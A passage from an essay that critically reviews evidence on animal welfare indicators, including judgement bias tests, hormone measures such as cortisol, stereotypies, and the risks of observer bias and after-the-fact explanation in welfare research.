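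The researchers checked several other explanations. The two groups ate freely available food equally fast, drank similar amounts of sugar solution, were about equally active, and did equally well on the training tones before and after the change of housing. These results make hunger, sluggishness and forgetting less likely explanations. But the statistics imply that there were only nine rats, so these checks could easily have missed a real difference.

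### Seventy-one studies of judgement bias

Lagisz and colleagues combined the results of 71 studies that changed animals' conditions without drugs. The studies covered 22 species, from bees to monkeys, and most compared ordinary conditions with either stressful or enriched ones. To put the results on one scale, they divided the difference between two groups' average responses by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. On this scale, known as Hedges' g, 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

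The average effect was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.37. Animals in better conditions tended to respond slightly more optimistically. If responses in both groups follow a bell curve, an animal from the better conditions will respond more optimistically than one from the worse conditions about 56% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56. An experiment would need nearly 400 animals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

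The results also varied a great deal. A statistic called I² estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond what chance differences between samples would produce, and here it was 76%. Some of the patterns make sense:

- The effect was 0.25 for cues halfway between the training cues and 0.30 for those nearer the negative one, but only 0.06 for the positive training cue itself. Mood should matter most when the outcome is uncertain.
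- Tests in which the animal chooses between two actions gave an average of 0.43, compared with 0.15 for tests in which it either acts or does nothing. An animal that does nothing may expect something bad, but it may also have failed to notice the cue.
- The effect was 0.37 in males and 0.10 in females, which is harder to explain.

Even so, the four most promising factors together explained only about 7% of the variation. The review also reports an average of about 0.6, using only the cue from each comparison that had the largest difference in the overall direction. This average is probably too high, because picking the largest of several noisy differences would give a positive average even if the conditions had no effect.

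Lagisz and colleagues conclude that judgement bias tests are a valid way to measure how animals feel, but acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish. To decide which of two conditions was better, they used the original researchers' prediction. If there was none, they considered whether animals avoid the condition, and then how it had affected other indicators. So the average of 0.20 shows how well the test agrees with researchers' expectations about what animals like. It might be low because the test is weak, or because many of the treatments were mild and hardly affected how the animals felt, as the reviewers suggest. More studies of the same kind would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

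I think the results support using the test to compare large groups, but they give little reason to trust it for a single animal. The quality of the underlying studies is also in some doubt. Only 113 of the 459 effects came from trials reported as blinded, meaning that the people running them did not know which animals had received which treatment. The reviewers found no sign that blinding changed the results or that researchers had left disappointing ones unpublished. But *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety* (2024), a more recent meta-analysis of antidepressants in other animal tests, warns readers to consider the risk of bias in individual studies when interpreting an average.

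Two experiments on goats produced unexpected results that are hard to interpret. In one, which Mandel-Briefer describes, researchers compared nine goats rescued from poor conditions more than two years earlier with nine that had no known history of neglect. The rescued females were more optimistic than the other females. Perhaps they were enjoying the contrast with their old lives, or perhaps the test was measuring something else. The other experiment, reported in *Judgement bias in goats (Capra hircus)* (Baciadonna et al., 2016), found that grooming goats had no effect on their judgements. Either the test missed an improvement in mood or the goats did not much care about grooming. The researchers would need separate evidence that goats enjoy grooming before counting this result against the test.

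### Drugs that alter mood

Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, combined 20 papers on 27 drugs, with most results coming from rats. They expected drugs that relieve depression or anxiety in people to make animals more optimistic, and drugs that cause these conditions to make them more pessimistic.

Overall, the effect was 0.24 in the predicted direction, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.53, so the data were consistent with no effect. I² was about 90%, even higher than in the studies that changed animals' conditions. Reboxetine, an antidepressant, and clonidine, which doctors sometimes prescribe for anxiety, were expected to make the animals more optimistic but made them less optimistic. Both drugs act on the adrenergic system, which is involved in the early stages of a stress response.

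Neville and colleagues then excluded these drugs, which removed 43 of the 557 effects. The average rose to 0.40 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.74), and I² stayed at about 90%. They say they made this decision after seeing the results. They excluded the drugs because the evidence on how they affect mood is mixed, and depression and anxiety are among their known side effects. Those are good reasons, but the facts were available beforehand, and people would have been less likely to look for them if the drugs had worked as predicted. I would treat the 0.24 as the result and the 0.40 as a hypothesis for new experiments to test.

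The odd result has two explanations, which have opposite implications for the test. A single dose of these drugs may produce a state like stress. If it made the animals feel worse, the test worked and the prediction was wrong. But adrenergic drugs can also sedate, and a drowsy animal that responds slowly will look pessimistic whatever its mood. The animals were slower to respond even to the cue that always meant food. This could be a sign of sedation or of low mood, since the rats in unpredictable housing were also slower after the food tone and the researchers took that as a sign of low mood.

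Side effects may also explain why larger differences in dose went with smaller effects on judgement, the opposite of what one might expect. Neville and colleagues suggest that high doses are more likely to cause nausea, sedation or loss of appetite, which interfere with the task. They recommend that researchers measure activity and food intake alongside judgement bias. Evidence that a drug makes animals more optimistic would be more convincing if the drug changed neither.

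This would still not show that the drug worked by changing how the animal felt. The drug may not have altered the animal's mood as it would a person's, and the mood may not have altered the animal's choice. A drug could also make food more attractive, make the noise less unpleasant or affect attention, and any of these might change how an animal responds to an ambiguous tone. Neville and colleagues accept this. They think the experiments show that the test can detect the brain states that go with good or bad moods in people, which is a weaker claim than that it detects the moods themselves.

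The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from people. Researchers have adapted the test for human volunteers, and Neville and colleagues report that the results correlate with answers to questionnaires about anxiety and mood. Rats can't report what they feel, so researchers can compare their results only with how the rats were treated.

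## Animal studies that compare many indicators in the same individuals

Researchers can also test indicators by recording many of them in the same animals and checking whether the indicators agree, as Campbell and Fiske recommended. Many studies report that a treatment changed two indicators in the same direction, but most measured the indicators in different birds or averaged them over groups.

### Sixty hens in three kinds of pen

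Some of the most thorough tests come from the University of Bristol. In *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens* (2009), Nicol, Caplen and colleagues moved 60 hens between three kinds of pen: one with a bare wire floor, one with wood shavings, and one with peat, perches and a nest box. Each hen lived in each kind twice, for 35 days at a time. The researchers recorded over 100 responses per hen and let each hen choose between every pair of pen types.

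The researchers used each hen's choice of environment as the benchmark for the other indicators. Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, calls preference a gold standard for welfare assessment because only a hen can tell us what matters to her. The choices were at least consistent. When a hen faced the same pair of environments six times, she usually picked the same one five or more times. Hens that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more often than chance would predict. Because hens differed in which environment they preferred, the researchers compared each hen's responses in the pen she chose with her responses in the one she rejected.

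In the pens they chose, hens had lower body temperatures, blood glucose and ratios of heterophils to lymphocytes. They also digested their feed better, groomed themselves more and reacted less to new objects. Many other indicators that researchers had considered valid showed no link with choice.

Two years later, Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2011), in *Relationships between multiple welfare indicators measured in individual chickens*, used the same hens to compare the indicators with one another. In one behavioural measure, a novel object test, the researchers put something unfamiliar in the pen, such as a striped ball, a green apple or an inflated balloon, and recorded each hen's behaviour every ten seconds for five minutes. Hens that stood alert and were slow to approach tended to show less physiological stress, although welfare scientists usually interpret this behaviour as fear, which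 might be expected to accompany more stress.

| In the novel object test | Physiological measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More time alert | Acute-phase protein | −0.34 |
| More time alert | Blood glucose | −0.24 |
| Slower to approach | Acute-phase protein | −0.26 |
| Slower to approach | Foot temperature | −0.29 |
| More time interacting with the object | Acute-phase protein | 0.25 |

The researchers count higher values of all three physiological measures as signs of stress. None of the correlations is strong, and even the largest implies that alertness and the protein share only about 12% of their variation. But they all point in the same direction, and they fit the earlier finding that hens were slower to approach a new object in the pens they chose. Nicol and colleagues suggest that the test may be a good indicator, but that people have been interpreting it backwards. Perhaps a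 hen in a bare pen hurries to a ball because she has little else to do. If breeders used the test to select calm hens, they might be selecting for the wrong response.

The study also cast doubt on corticosterone, which Nicol and colleagues describe as the most widely used physiological measure in welfare studies. They concluded that its basal level (the level in an undisturbed hen) was unrelated to the hens' preferences or to the other welfare indicators. That is slightly too strong, because they also report a correlation of −0.31 between corticosterone and body weight, about as large as many of the correlations they interpret. But corticosterone had no correlation of that size with the hens' behaviour or the other blood measures.

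### Differences between hens and changes within a hen

The correlation with body weight could mean that heavy hens have less corticosterone than light hens. It could also mean that any given hen has less corticosterone at times when she is heavier. These are separate claims, and one can be true when the other is false. Suppose a researcher counts the alarm calls of three hens on three days and measures a hormone each time:

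| | Alarm calls on days 1, 2 and 3 | Hormone level on days 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hen A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Hen B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Hen C | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Each hen calls more on days when her hormone level is higher, so the correlation within every hen is 1. But the hens that call most on average have the lowest average hormone levels, and the correlation between the hens' averages is −1. Someone who pooled all nine pairs of numbers would get a correlation of −0.8 and might conclude that the hormone falls when a hen is alarmed. Hen C may simply be a noisy bird with a naturally low hormone level.

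Nicol and colleagues wanted to study changes within individual hens, but they calculated each correlation from 301 to 360 pooled records, one per hen for each 35-day phase. They do not describe removing the stable differences between hens first. They estimated that about 64% of the variation in body weight was between individual hens, so its correlation with corticosterone may partly reflect a difference between heavy and light birds. By contrast, they found no stable differences between hens in the acute-phase protein, so its correlation of −0.34 with alertness must come from changes over time.

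Some of those changes may have happened to all the hens at the same time. The alert, slow hens also tended to be heavier, with longer claws and more feather damage on the breast, and all of these could increase with age. The researchers also used a different object in each phase. If hens became more watchful with age, or found the later objects more alarming, and their protein levels fell over the same months for an unrelated reason, the two measures would be correlated even if neither was related to how the hens felt. The 2009 analysis is less open to this objection because it adjusted for the order in which each hen lived in the pens.

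Flock averages can mislead in a similar way. Nicol and colleagues describe an earlier study in which hens at low stocking densities died more often and had worse plumage than hens at higher densities, but also had relatively lighter livers, which suggested less stress. Severe pecking by some hens could explain this. The victims would lose feathers or die, while the hens that pecked them survived in fairly good condition. The flock would then have poor plumage and low stress on average, even if no single hen had both.

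The correlation a researcher needs depends on how the indicator will be used. A farmer who wants to know whether a hen is better off after a move needs an indicator that tracks changes within a hen, while an inspector who compares farms needs one that tracks differences between farms. Evidence that an indicator works for one of these purposes is not evidence that it works for the other.

### Preferred housing and optimism

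The Bristol researchers published a larger comparison, *Assessing animal welfare*, in 2022, and this time they included a judgement bias test. They hoped to estimate a hen's welfare from several measures together, without treating any one of them as ground truth, a method they called triangulation.

The researchers put 30 hens in pens with features that most hens prefer, including deep wood shavings, a dustbath and high perches, and gave them two treats on most days, such as sweetcorn, spaghetti or a heated pad to rest on. The other 30 lived on wire, heard four hours of white noise a day, and had two mildly unpleasant experiences on most days, such as recorded barking or a jet of water aimed at their tail feathers. The researchers tested the hens before the move, after 6 weeks and after 24 weeks. At the end, each hen made seven choices between a pen like her own and the middling kind of pen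 she had lived in at the start. About 73% of the hens in the preferred housing chose their own kind of pen, compared with 25% of the others. The researchers could therefore group the hens either by whether they had the housing most hens prefer or by which pen each hen chose.

Only 24 hens took the judgement bias test, because training them for it takes a long time. Those in the preferred housing were no more optimistic overall than those on wire. At 6 weeks, the nine hens that individually preferred their own housing pecked at ambiguous cues more often than the 15 that did not, by about 13 percentage points (P = 0.048). At 24 weeks there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest that hens may get used to their circumstances.

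The evidence for this idea is thin. The difference at 6 weeks was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They also measured each hen's preference only at the end of the experiment, months after the one judgement bias test that agreed with it. Nicol later described optimism and pessimism in these hens as individual traits without a strong link to preference.

Judgement bias was not related to any other indicator either. The researchers checked this only at the start, when all the hens lived in identical pens and may not have differed much in welfare.

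Several of the other indicators matched the hens' preferences better. At both 6 and 24 weeks, hens in the preferred housing spent more time foraging on the ground and had drier droppings, as hens in preferred environments had in the earlier work. At 24 weeks they also had a lower pulse when held, at 309 beats a minute compared with 330. Corticosterone and the ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes did not differ between the two kinds of housing. There were 168 comparisons between preference groups and these indicators, so around eight would be expected to reach the usual significance threshold by chance if nothing had any effect. The differences in foraging and droppings were much too large to be due to chance.

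The pens themselves may have produced some of this agreement. A hen on wire has no litter to scratch in, so she forages less. Litter also wears down claws, and scratching in it may strengthen legs, which would explain why the hens in preferred housing had shorter claws and stiffer leg bones. These measures would be correlated even if the two groups of hens felt the same.

*Assessing animal welfare* concludes that the approaches "did not converge to identify a precise state of animal welfare", but that preference and a fairly small set of other measures correspond robustly. So housing that hens prefer has several repeatable effects on them, but the experiment did not show that a single state underlies those effects.

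### Hair cortisol on farms

The Bristol hens lived in small experimental pens, whereas *The Relation between Hair-Cortisol Concentration and Various Welfare Assessments* (van Eerdenburg, Hof and colleagues, 2021) covers 58 commercial dairy farms in the Netherlands. The researchers measured cortisol in 548 hair samples, usually from ten cows per farm, and compared each farm's average with nine ways of assessing welfare. They also asked veterinarians to classify the farms as weak, sufficient or good. If high cortisol means poor welfare, farms with better scores should have had less of it.

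| Assessment | Correlation with hair cortisol |
|---|---|
| Welfare Quality, a European protocol | 0.09 |
| Modified Welfare Quality | 0.43 |
| Welfare Monitor | 0.46 |
| Cow Compass, welfare score | −0.23 |
| Cow Comfort Scoring System | −0.02 |
| Veterinarians' estimate | −0.28 |

Only the veterinarians' estimate correlated significantly in the expected direction, and that correlation was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Two protocols had clear correlations in the opposite direction. Noise in the hair measurements is unlikely to explain these results, because across farms, averages from the first five samples correlated at 0.78 with averages from the other five.

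The assessments did not agree well with one another either. The Welfare Monitor and the modified Welfare Quality protocol correlated at 0.98, but the first is based on the second, so Campbell and Fiske would have called this agreement between nearly identical methods. The Cow Compass welfare score correlated at −0.30 with the modified protocol, although both are supposed to rise with welfare. Van Eerdenburg and colleagues could not tell whether the problem lay with the hair test or the protocols.

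Their most striking result was that hair cortisol was higher on farms whose cows had better access to pasture, according to the Welfare Quality measure (0.65). The researchers took the hair in April and May, so it had probably grown while the cows were still indoors for the winter. They suggest that farms without pasture may have better barns, because their cows stay indoors all year. However, *Comparison of the welfare of beef cattle in housed and grazing systems* (Cooke, Mullan and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in summer, when it compared a grazing herd of 30 with an indoor herd of 30. The grazing cattle seemed more content and sociable to an observer, but they had more cortisol in their hair. The observer rated each herd as a whole, so the study couldn't test whether the individual cattle with the most cortisol were the least content.

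The hair test had some success with pigs. Carroll, Boyle and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying physiological measures of lifetime welfare status in pigs*, followed 66 pigs from 7 weeks of age until slaughter and recorded injuries, illness and behaviour at four ages. They then measured cortisol in hair from 65 of the pigs and two acute-phase proteins in blood from 51. They reported differences between groups, not correlations. Pigs with bitten tails averaged 47.9 picograms of cortisol per milligram of hair, compared with 42.2 for the rest. The AUROC was 0.75, which means that if you paired a bitten pig with an unbitten one at random, the bitten pig would have more cortisol in about three-quarters of such pairs.

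One of the proteins, haptoglobin, was more than twice as high in pigs with moderate or severe tail wounds as in the others, but it was little better than guessing at identifying bitten pigs in general (AUROC 0.58). The other protein was no better (0.57). Observers' ratings of how content, playful or frustrated each pig looked, made using a method that Wemelsfelder helped to develop, were unrelated to any of the physiological measures. The success with tail biting also calls for some caution, because the researchers tried the three physiological measures on 12 kinds of injury or illness, and this was the only one of the 36 combinations with an AUROC of at least 0.70.

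Newer studies have also mostly found weak or inconsistent agreement. *Genetic analysis of stress hormone levels in hair of healthy nursery pigs* (2025) compared hormones in pigs' hair with a standard behavioural test of how they cope with stress, and found correlations from −0.03 to 0.22. The review *Do stereotypies help or harm?* (2025) covers 99 articles on zoo mammals, horses and dogs. Some report strong correlations between cortisol and behavioural signs of stress, while others report little or none. In *Effect of Stocking Density on Behavioural and Physiological Traits of Laying Hens* (2025), blood tests gave little support to what the researchers inferred from the hens' behaviour.

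### Why the indicators disagree

The simplest explanation is that some of the indicators are bad. The 2026 review *Cortisol in Saliva, Urine, Feces, and Hair* describes an experiment that tested hair cortisol. Over four weeks, researchers gave 38 young female pigs 14 injections of ACTH, the pituitary hormone that prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Hair cortisol did not rise in the pigs, but it did in cattle given the same treatment. Pig hair may therefore not reliably record cortisol, which makes the result for tail-bitten pigs harder to interpret. The cattle finding makes it harder to blame the Dutch result on the hair test. If cow hair does record cortisol, then either the protocols miss something important or cortisol is a poor guide to a cow's welfare, perhaps because so many other things affect it. For example, *Positive Correlation of Social Rank and Hair Cortisol Concentration*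 (Ninomiya, Nishi and colleagues, 2024) found less cortisol in cows of lower social rank, though one might expect them to be more stressed.

We should expect mediocre indicators to correlate only weakly with each other, even if they all measure the same thing. Suppose that welfare is a single state, that two indicators each have a correlation of 0.4 with it, and that nothing else connects them. Their correlation with each other will be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Nicol and colleagues reported only correlations stronger than 0.24, whether positive or negative, so they would have left this one out.

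Small studies can easily miss correlations of this size. A study of 24 hens has less than a one in three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and would need about 85 hens for an 80% chance. *Assessing animal welfare* acknowledges that its null results on judgement bias may not mean that no relationship exists. But low power cannot explain all the results. The Dutch study had enough farms for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about −0.36, and it found significant correlations in the opposite direction.

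Unreliable tests make the problem worse. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that the tasks agreed only partially with other welfare indicators and that dogs often got different results when retested. In one experiment with 16 Labradors, more than half of the variation in how quickly the dogs approached was related to how well they learned about locations. A test that partly measures learning will agree less well with measures of mood, however many dogs take it.

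Indicators may also disagree because they cover different periods. Haptoglobin stays high for some days after an injury, while hair cortisol can reflect several months. A pig that was lame at 15 weeks could therefore have normal haptoglobin at slaughter but extra cortisol in its hair. The cortisol review describes another experiment in which crowding piglets and repeatedly mixing them with unfamiliar ones for three weeks raised the cortisol in their hair but not in their saliva. Researchers could test this explanation by taking saliva every few days while the hair grows. If timing is the problem, the average of the saliva samples should agree with the hair much better than any single sample does.

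Individual animals may also respond differently to the same conditions. Kremer, van Reenen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-invasive physiological indicators of welfare in dairy cows*, changed the housing of 48 cows every week for six weeks. Half the cows got steadily better housing, with more space and extra brushes, while the others got steadily worse housing, with less space, no brushes and frequent changes of company. The worsening housing raised the cows' heart rates and reduced their milk production. Heart-rate variability, which people often take as a sign of a good state when it is high, rose in the improving housing among cows that were less active, less fearful or less sociable. Against expectations, it also rose in the worsening housing among the more active cows. An average over all the cows could hide responses like these, and a correlation between individuals could have the wrong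 sign.

Finally, welfare may consist of several separate states. A hen could be free of pain but bored, and no single number would describe her state. The best evidence for this from Bristol is that comfort behaviour, such as preening, stretching and dustbathing, was unrelated to the group of measures that included alertness, glucose and the acute-phase protein. Hens are highly motivated to perform comfort behaviour, and they groomed themselves more in the pens they chose, but some of the measures in that group were also associated with the hens' choices. Nicol and colleagues therefore recommend measuring comfort behaviour separately. They may be right, although two mediocre indicators of a single state could also appear unrelated.

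If welfare has separate parts, it would be a mistake to discard an indicator because it disagrees with the rest, or to average them all into one score. But researchers who explain disagreement this way risk the HARKing that Mason warns against, unless they predict in advance which indicators belong together. For example, a researcher who thinks that pain and boredom are separate could give lame hens a painkiller without changing their pens. The proposed signs of pain should then improve together, while the proposed signs of boredom should stay much the same.

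## How stress hormones and other accepted indicators misled researchers

Cortisol can disagree with other welfare indicators because it also rises during exercise and during activities that animals seek out. *The usefulness of measuring glucocorticoids for assessing animal welfare* (Ralph and Tilbrook, 2016) collects blood cortisol measurements from pigs and sheep after various events.

| Animal | Event | Cortisol (nanograms per millilitre) |
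|---|---|---|
| Female pig | Mating | Over 60 |
| Female pig | An hour of confinement | 94 |
| Female pig | Meeting a boar | 100 |
| Female pig | Five minutes with a rope around the snout | 108 |
| Sheep | Isolation and restraint | 30–40 |
| Sheep | Exercise | 60–70 |
| Sheep | A dose of insulin | 60–80 |
| Sheep | Sights and sounds that included a barking dog | 80–100 |
| Sheep | A bacterial toxin | 110–130 |

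Anyone who ranked these events by cortisol would conclude that meeting a boar is about as bad for a sow as having a rope around her snout, and that exercise is nearly twice as bad for a sheep as being restrained alone. We can't be sure that meeting a boar or exercising was pleasant, since a sow may not welcome every boar and the sheep may not have wanted to run. The insulin result is easier to interpret. Insulin lowers blood sugar and cortisol helps restore it, so cortisol could rise even if the sheep felt no fear.

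Researchers can't use cortisol alone to distinguish restraint, low blood sugar and rewards, because several pathways in the brain lead to the same glands. In rodents, restraint and electric shocks activate regions such as the amygdala, which is involved in fear, before the signal reaches the hypothalamus. Low blood sugar and lack of oxygen tend to act on the hypothalamus directly, and rewards act through another circuit. From the hypothalamus onwards, the chain of hormones is the same. Both the winner and the loser of a social contest can end up with raised cortisol.

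The amount of hormone in the blood is also an imperfect guide to how much reaches the rest of the body. Blood proteins normally carry 80 to 90% of it, and only the free remainder can enter cells. In one study, ewes with scrapie, a fatal brain disease, had normal total cortisol but more free cortisol than healthy ewes, because the carrier protein held it less tightly. Enzymes inside organs can also activate or inactivate the hormone.

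Ralph and Tilbrook would like researchers to study the brain regions that send signals to the hypothalamus, to find out whether fear or reward caused a rise in stress hormones. That would address the ambiguity directly, but a farm inspector probably couldn't do it. A simpler precaution is to include an exciting, pleasant condition in the experiment, as the goat researchers did.

### Chronic stress and normal hormone levels

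An animal under prolonged stress may have normal cortisol. Cortisol and other glucocorticoids limit their own release. When their level in the blood rises, the hypothalamus and pituitary reduce the signals that stimulate the adrenal glands. According to Mormède, Andanson and colleagues (2007), in *Exploration of the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal function as a tool to evaluate animal welfare*, hormone secretion is usually unchanged in chronic stress, the subject of many farm studies. *Glucocorticoids in relation to behavior, morphology, and physiology as proxy indicators* (2023), a review of 517 experiments, reports that chronically stressed animals may even have lower baseline levels than comparison animals.

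Some null results are hard to interpret. The Bristol hens that spent 24 weeks on wire, with regular unpleasant experiences, had about as much corticosterone as the hens in preferred housing. The hens on wire may not have been very stressed, or their hormone systems may have adjusted to chronic stress.

Researchers can test for chronic stress by taking a baseline sample from each animal, injecting the same dose of the pituitary hormone ACTH and measuring how much cortisol the adrenal glands release. Chronic stress can make the glands more sensitive, so a stressed animal may release more cortisol than an unstressed one with the same baseline. A second test uses dexamethasone, a synthetic glucocorticoid that normally suppresses cortisol but may suppress it less in a chronically stressed animal.

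These tests can reveal changes that a baseline sample would miss, but they don't show what caused the changes. An ACTH injection bypasses the brain, so at best the result reflects how hard the adrenal glands have been working, which may be for reasons other than distress. Prolonged stress can also make animals respond either more or less strongly to later stressors.

In 79% of the experiments in the 2023 review, researchers measured hormones only in undisturbed animals, without using a challenge. They found a consistent effect on hormones in about 40% of those experiments, compared with 33% of the experiments in which they measured hormones only after a challenge or some other stressor. The experiments involved different species and treatments, so this doesn't show that measuring after a challenge is less sensitive, but it gives no sign that challenges solve the problem.

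### Errors from taking the sample

Rushen (1991), in *Problems associated with the interpretation of physiological data*, advised scepticism about welfare claims based on stress hormones because studies gave inconsistent results. He also pointed out that occasional blood samples don't accurately measure a hormone that the body releases in bursts. In cattle and sheep the bursts come roughly every 90 minutes, so a researcher who samples each animal once may test one cow at a peak and the next in a trough.

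Repeated sampling reduces random error fairly well. Averaging four samples halves it if they are taken far enough apart to be independent. Yet about a quarter of the experiments in the 2023 review measured glucocorticoids only once.

Taking more samples doesn't remove the bias when sampling itself changes hormone levels more in one group than in another. Suppose a researcher compares hens in cages, which she can reach at once, with hens in a large pen, which she has to chase for several minutes. Even if both groups started with the same level of corticosterone, the hens from the pen would have more by the time she drew their blood. She might conclude that living in the pen is more stressful, and taking more samples in the same way would make her more confident in that mistake.

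An article from the Society for Endocrinology describes training animals to give samples voluntarily, so that nobody has to chase or restrain them. Collecting faeces also avoids this, but 58% of the experiments that used faeces found no effect on hormones, compared with 37% of those that used blood. The treatments in the faecal experiments may have been milder, or some laboratory tests may not suit the species, since animals break these hormones down in different ways. Otovic and Hutchinson (2015), in *Limits to using HPA axis activity as an indication of animal welfare*, accept that corticosteroids can be informative in some circumstances, but also describe various methodological and technical problems. A laboratory can check a new kind of sample by injecting animals with ACTH and seeing whether the measured hormone level rises, which is how researchers found that pig hair may be unreliable.

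### Repetitive behaviour

Some captive animals repeat the same movements for no obvious purpose. Tigers in zoos pace, elephants sway, and sows in small stalls chew on nothing until they froth at the mouth. Scientists call these behaviours stereotypies. Mason and Latham (2004) estimated in *Can't stop, won't stop* that more than 85 million animals on farms and in laboratories and zoos perform them.

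Stereotypies look like an obvious sign of suffering, and in one sense the evidence supports this. Mason and Latham gathered 196 studies of treatments that made stereotypies more or less common. In 68% of them, the treatment that increased stereotypies also produced other signs of poor welfare.

They got a very different result when they looked within a single environment. They found 90 studies that compared animals that performed more of the behaviour with animals that performed less, or the same animals when they were and weren't performing it. In 54 of these, more stereotypy went with better welfare, in 20 with worse welfare, and in 16 there was no clear link. So if two bears share a bare enclosure and only one paces, the one lying still could well be worse off.

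Studies of calves separated early from their mothers suggest how this could happen. Calves that sucked more without getting milk, or played more with their tongues, had lower heart rates, rested more and showed more physiological signs of being full (Mason and Kitchenham, 2025, *Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours*). Sucking may give a calf part of what it is missing, an effect that Mason and Latham call "do-it-yourself enrichment". Repetition may also be soothing in itself.

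Some animals in bad conditions never develop a stereotypy. This was true of some pigs tethered in stalls, although they had struggled hard to escape and later had raised heart rates. Adult female cynomolgus monkeys may respond to isolation by becoming inactive, as depressed people sometimes do.

The count of 54 to 20 is only a rough guide, because it gives a small study the same weight as a large one and some of the signs of better welfare are ambiguous. A lower heart rate, for instance, may show only that a calf is less aroused. There are also clear exceptions. In *Stereotypic mice are aggressed by their cage mates*, for example, highly stereotypic mice received more aggression than others.

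Stereotypies can also outlast the conditions that caused them. They may become habits, or the animal may have developed a general difficulty in stopping what it is doing. Some children adopted from Romanian orphanages, where they had suffered extreme neglect, kept rocking their bodies in their new homes. The rocking was more common in those who had spent longer in an institution, and it usually declined with time. Mason, Coleman and McCowan (2026), in *Ethological scars?*, report that repetitive behaviour in laboratory macaques may similarly reflect the number and severity of bad experiences over a lifetime. A monkey that still paces after moving to a better cage may therefore be much happier than it was.

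Mason and Kitchenham applied the five validation tests described earlier to repetitive behaviour and concluded that it is a good indicator of long-lasting bad moods if used carefully. If a type of housing makes animals develop stereotypies, we can infer that the housing is bad for them. However, the absence of stereotypies isn't evidence of good welfare, and the amount is a poor way to compare welfare between individuals, strains or species. The start or end of a bout also seems to be a poor indicator of how the animal feels at that moment. Mason and Kitchenham present these rules as hypotheses because they did not search the literature systematically. Drugs are one exception to any simple rule, because rats will work for stimulants such as cocaine, which also make them lick and gnaw repetitively.

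Much of the trouble came from comparing individuals with an indicator that works for comparing environments. Mason (1991), in *Stereotypies and Suffering*, had already warned that the amount of stereotypy in an individual need not match how poor its welfare is. Researchers may also try to settle the question with hormones. The Society for Endocrinology's article describes scoring systems for behaviours that suggest stress, the best of which are validated against glucocorticoid levels. A scale validated this way could have the same faults as the hormone measure. If excitement makes a polar bear both pace and release cortisol, the two measures will agree even when the bear isn't distressed.

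### Explaining a result after seeing it

Knowing these complications should make researchers more careful, but it also gives them more ways to explain away a surprising result. They can interpret a rise in cortisol in barren housing as stress, and a fall as a sign that chronic stress has lowered the animals' baseline. Either explanation may be true, but choosing between them after seeing the data is HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), which Mason warns against.

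Mason and Mendl (1993), in *Why is There no Simple Way of Measuring Animal Welfare?*, list many other legitimate reasons why a measure might give unexpected results. An animal's response can depend on the type and duration of the stressor, the timing of the measurement, and whether the animal feels in control. It also varies between species, between individuals and over an individual's life. Such a list helps researchers plan an experiment, but after the experiment they can nearly always use it to explain away an unexpected result.

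In 105 of the 517 experiments in the 2023 review, the researchers did not predict whether the treatment would improve or worsen welfare. Across all 517, 39% found no effect on glucocorticoids, 23% found mixed effects and 38% found a consistent effect. The reviewers counted a change as consistent whether the hormone rose or fell, so the share of experiments in which it consistently changed as the researchers had predicted could be well below 38%.

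Taking more samples makes the problem worse unless the researcher decides beforehand which ones matter. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and she compares cortisol between two groups at four times. If the four tests are independent and each has the usual 5% false positive rate, she has about a 19% chance of finding at least one significant difference. If she had predicted a rise at one particular time, her chance of wrongly confirming that prediction would be 2.5%.

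Researchers can protect themselves by registering their predictions, including when they expect the hormone to change, before they collect any data. It is harder to know how often researchers have drawn wrong conclusions because they had no such plan. Where Mason's group could not work out the aims of a judgement bias paper, the researchers who wrote it may have changed their aims after seeing the results, or just written a confusing introduction.

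### Observers who know what to expect

A prediction can also influence the data. In one of three trials on veterinary students, the students recorded more panting in cattle they believed to be hot. All three trials showed that information about the animals' conditions can bias how people score behaviour and welfare.

Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias*, asked why researchers who study the behaviour of captive animals so rarely use blinding. They surveyed people at a 2014 conference and received 39 responses before a talk and workshop on the subject and 51 afterwards. Respondents rated how prone four kinds of research are to expectation bias, from 1 to 10.

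| | No expectations | Strong expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Objective method | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Subjective method | 5.1 | 8.2 |

Researchers who attended a workshop on bias considered an objective method used by someone with strong expectations to be at least as risky as a subjective method used by someone with none. They estimated that researchers have strong expectations in about 70% of studies in their field. But they thought bias had affected their own results less than it had affected similar work by their peers. That might be true of people who choose to attend such a workshop, but we would also expect them to think so if people notice bias more easily in others.

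Before the workshop, respondents rated blinding the most effective measure. They also thought that preventing bias in their next study was highly important, but much less feasible. Blinding is difficult because an observer who watches a hen scratching in deep litter knows that she has litter. Researchers can partly solve this by having a colleague remove the labels from blood samples, recording calls so that the listener never sees the pen, or moving every hen to the same plain test arena before filming her. If none of this is possible, they can at least use observers who don't know the hypothesis, or balance observers with opposite expectations across the treatments.

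Using several observers doesn't correct a bias they all share. In *Observer bias*, Ruxton and Colegrave imagine two colleagues marking the same student presentations from opposite sides of a lecture theatre. Sitting apart doesn't make their judgements independent if they have already persuaded each other to hold the same views about good experiments.

### When the indicator becomes the goal

An indicator that works well in research may work less well once people have a reason to improve the score. In *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure* (2023), Browning and Veit apply a general account of this problem, which John and colleagues call proxy failure. A regulator has a goal and rewards others according to a proxy for it. The people who seek the reward then have an incentive to improve the proxy, whether or not this serves the goal, so the proxy tracks the goal less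 closely over time.

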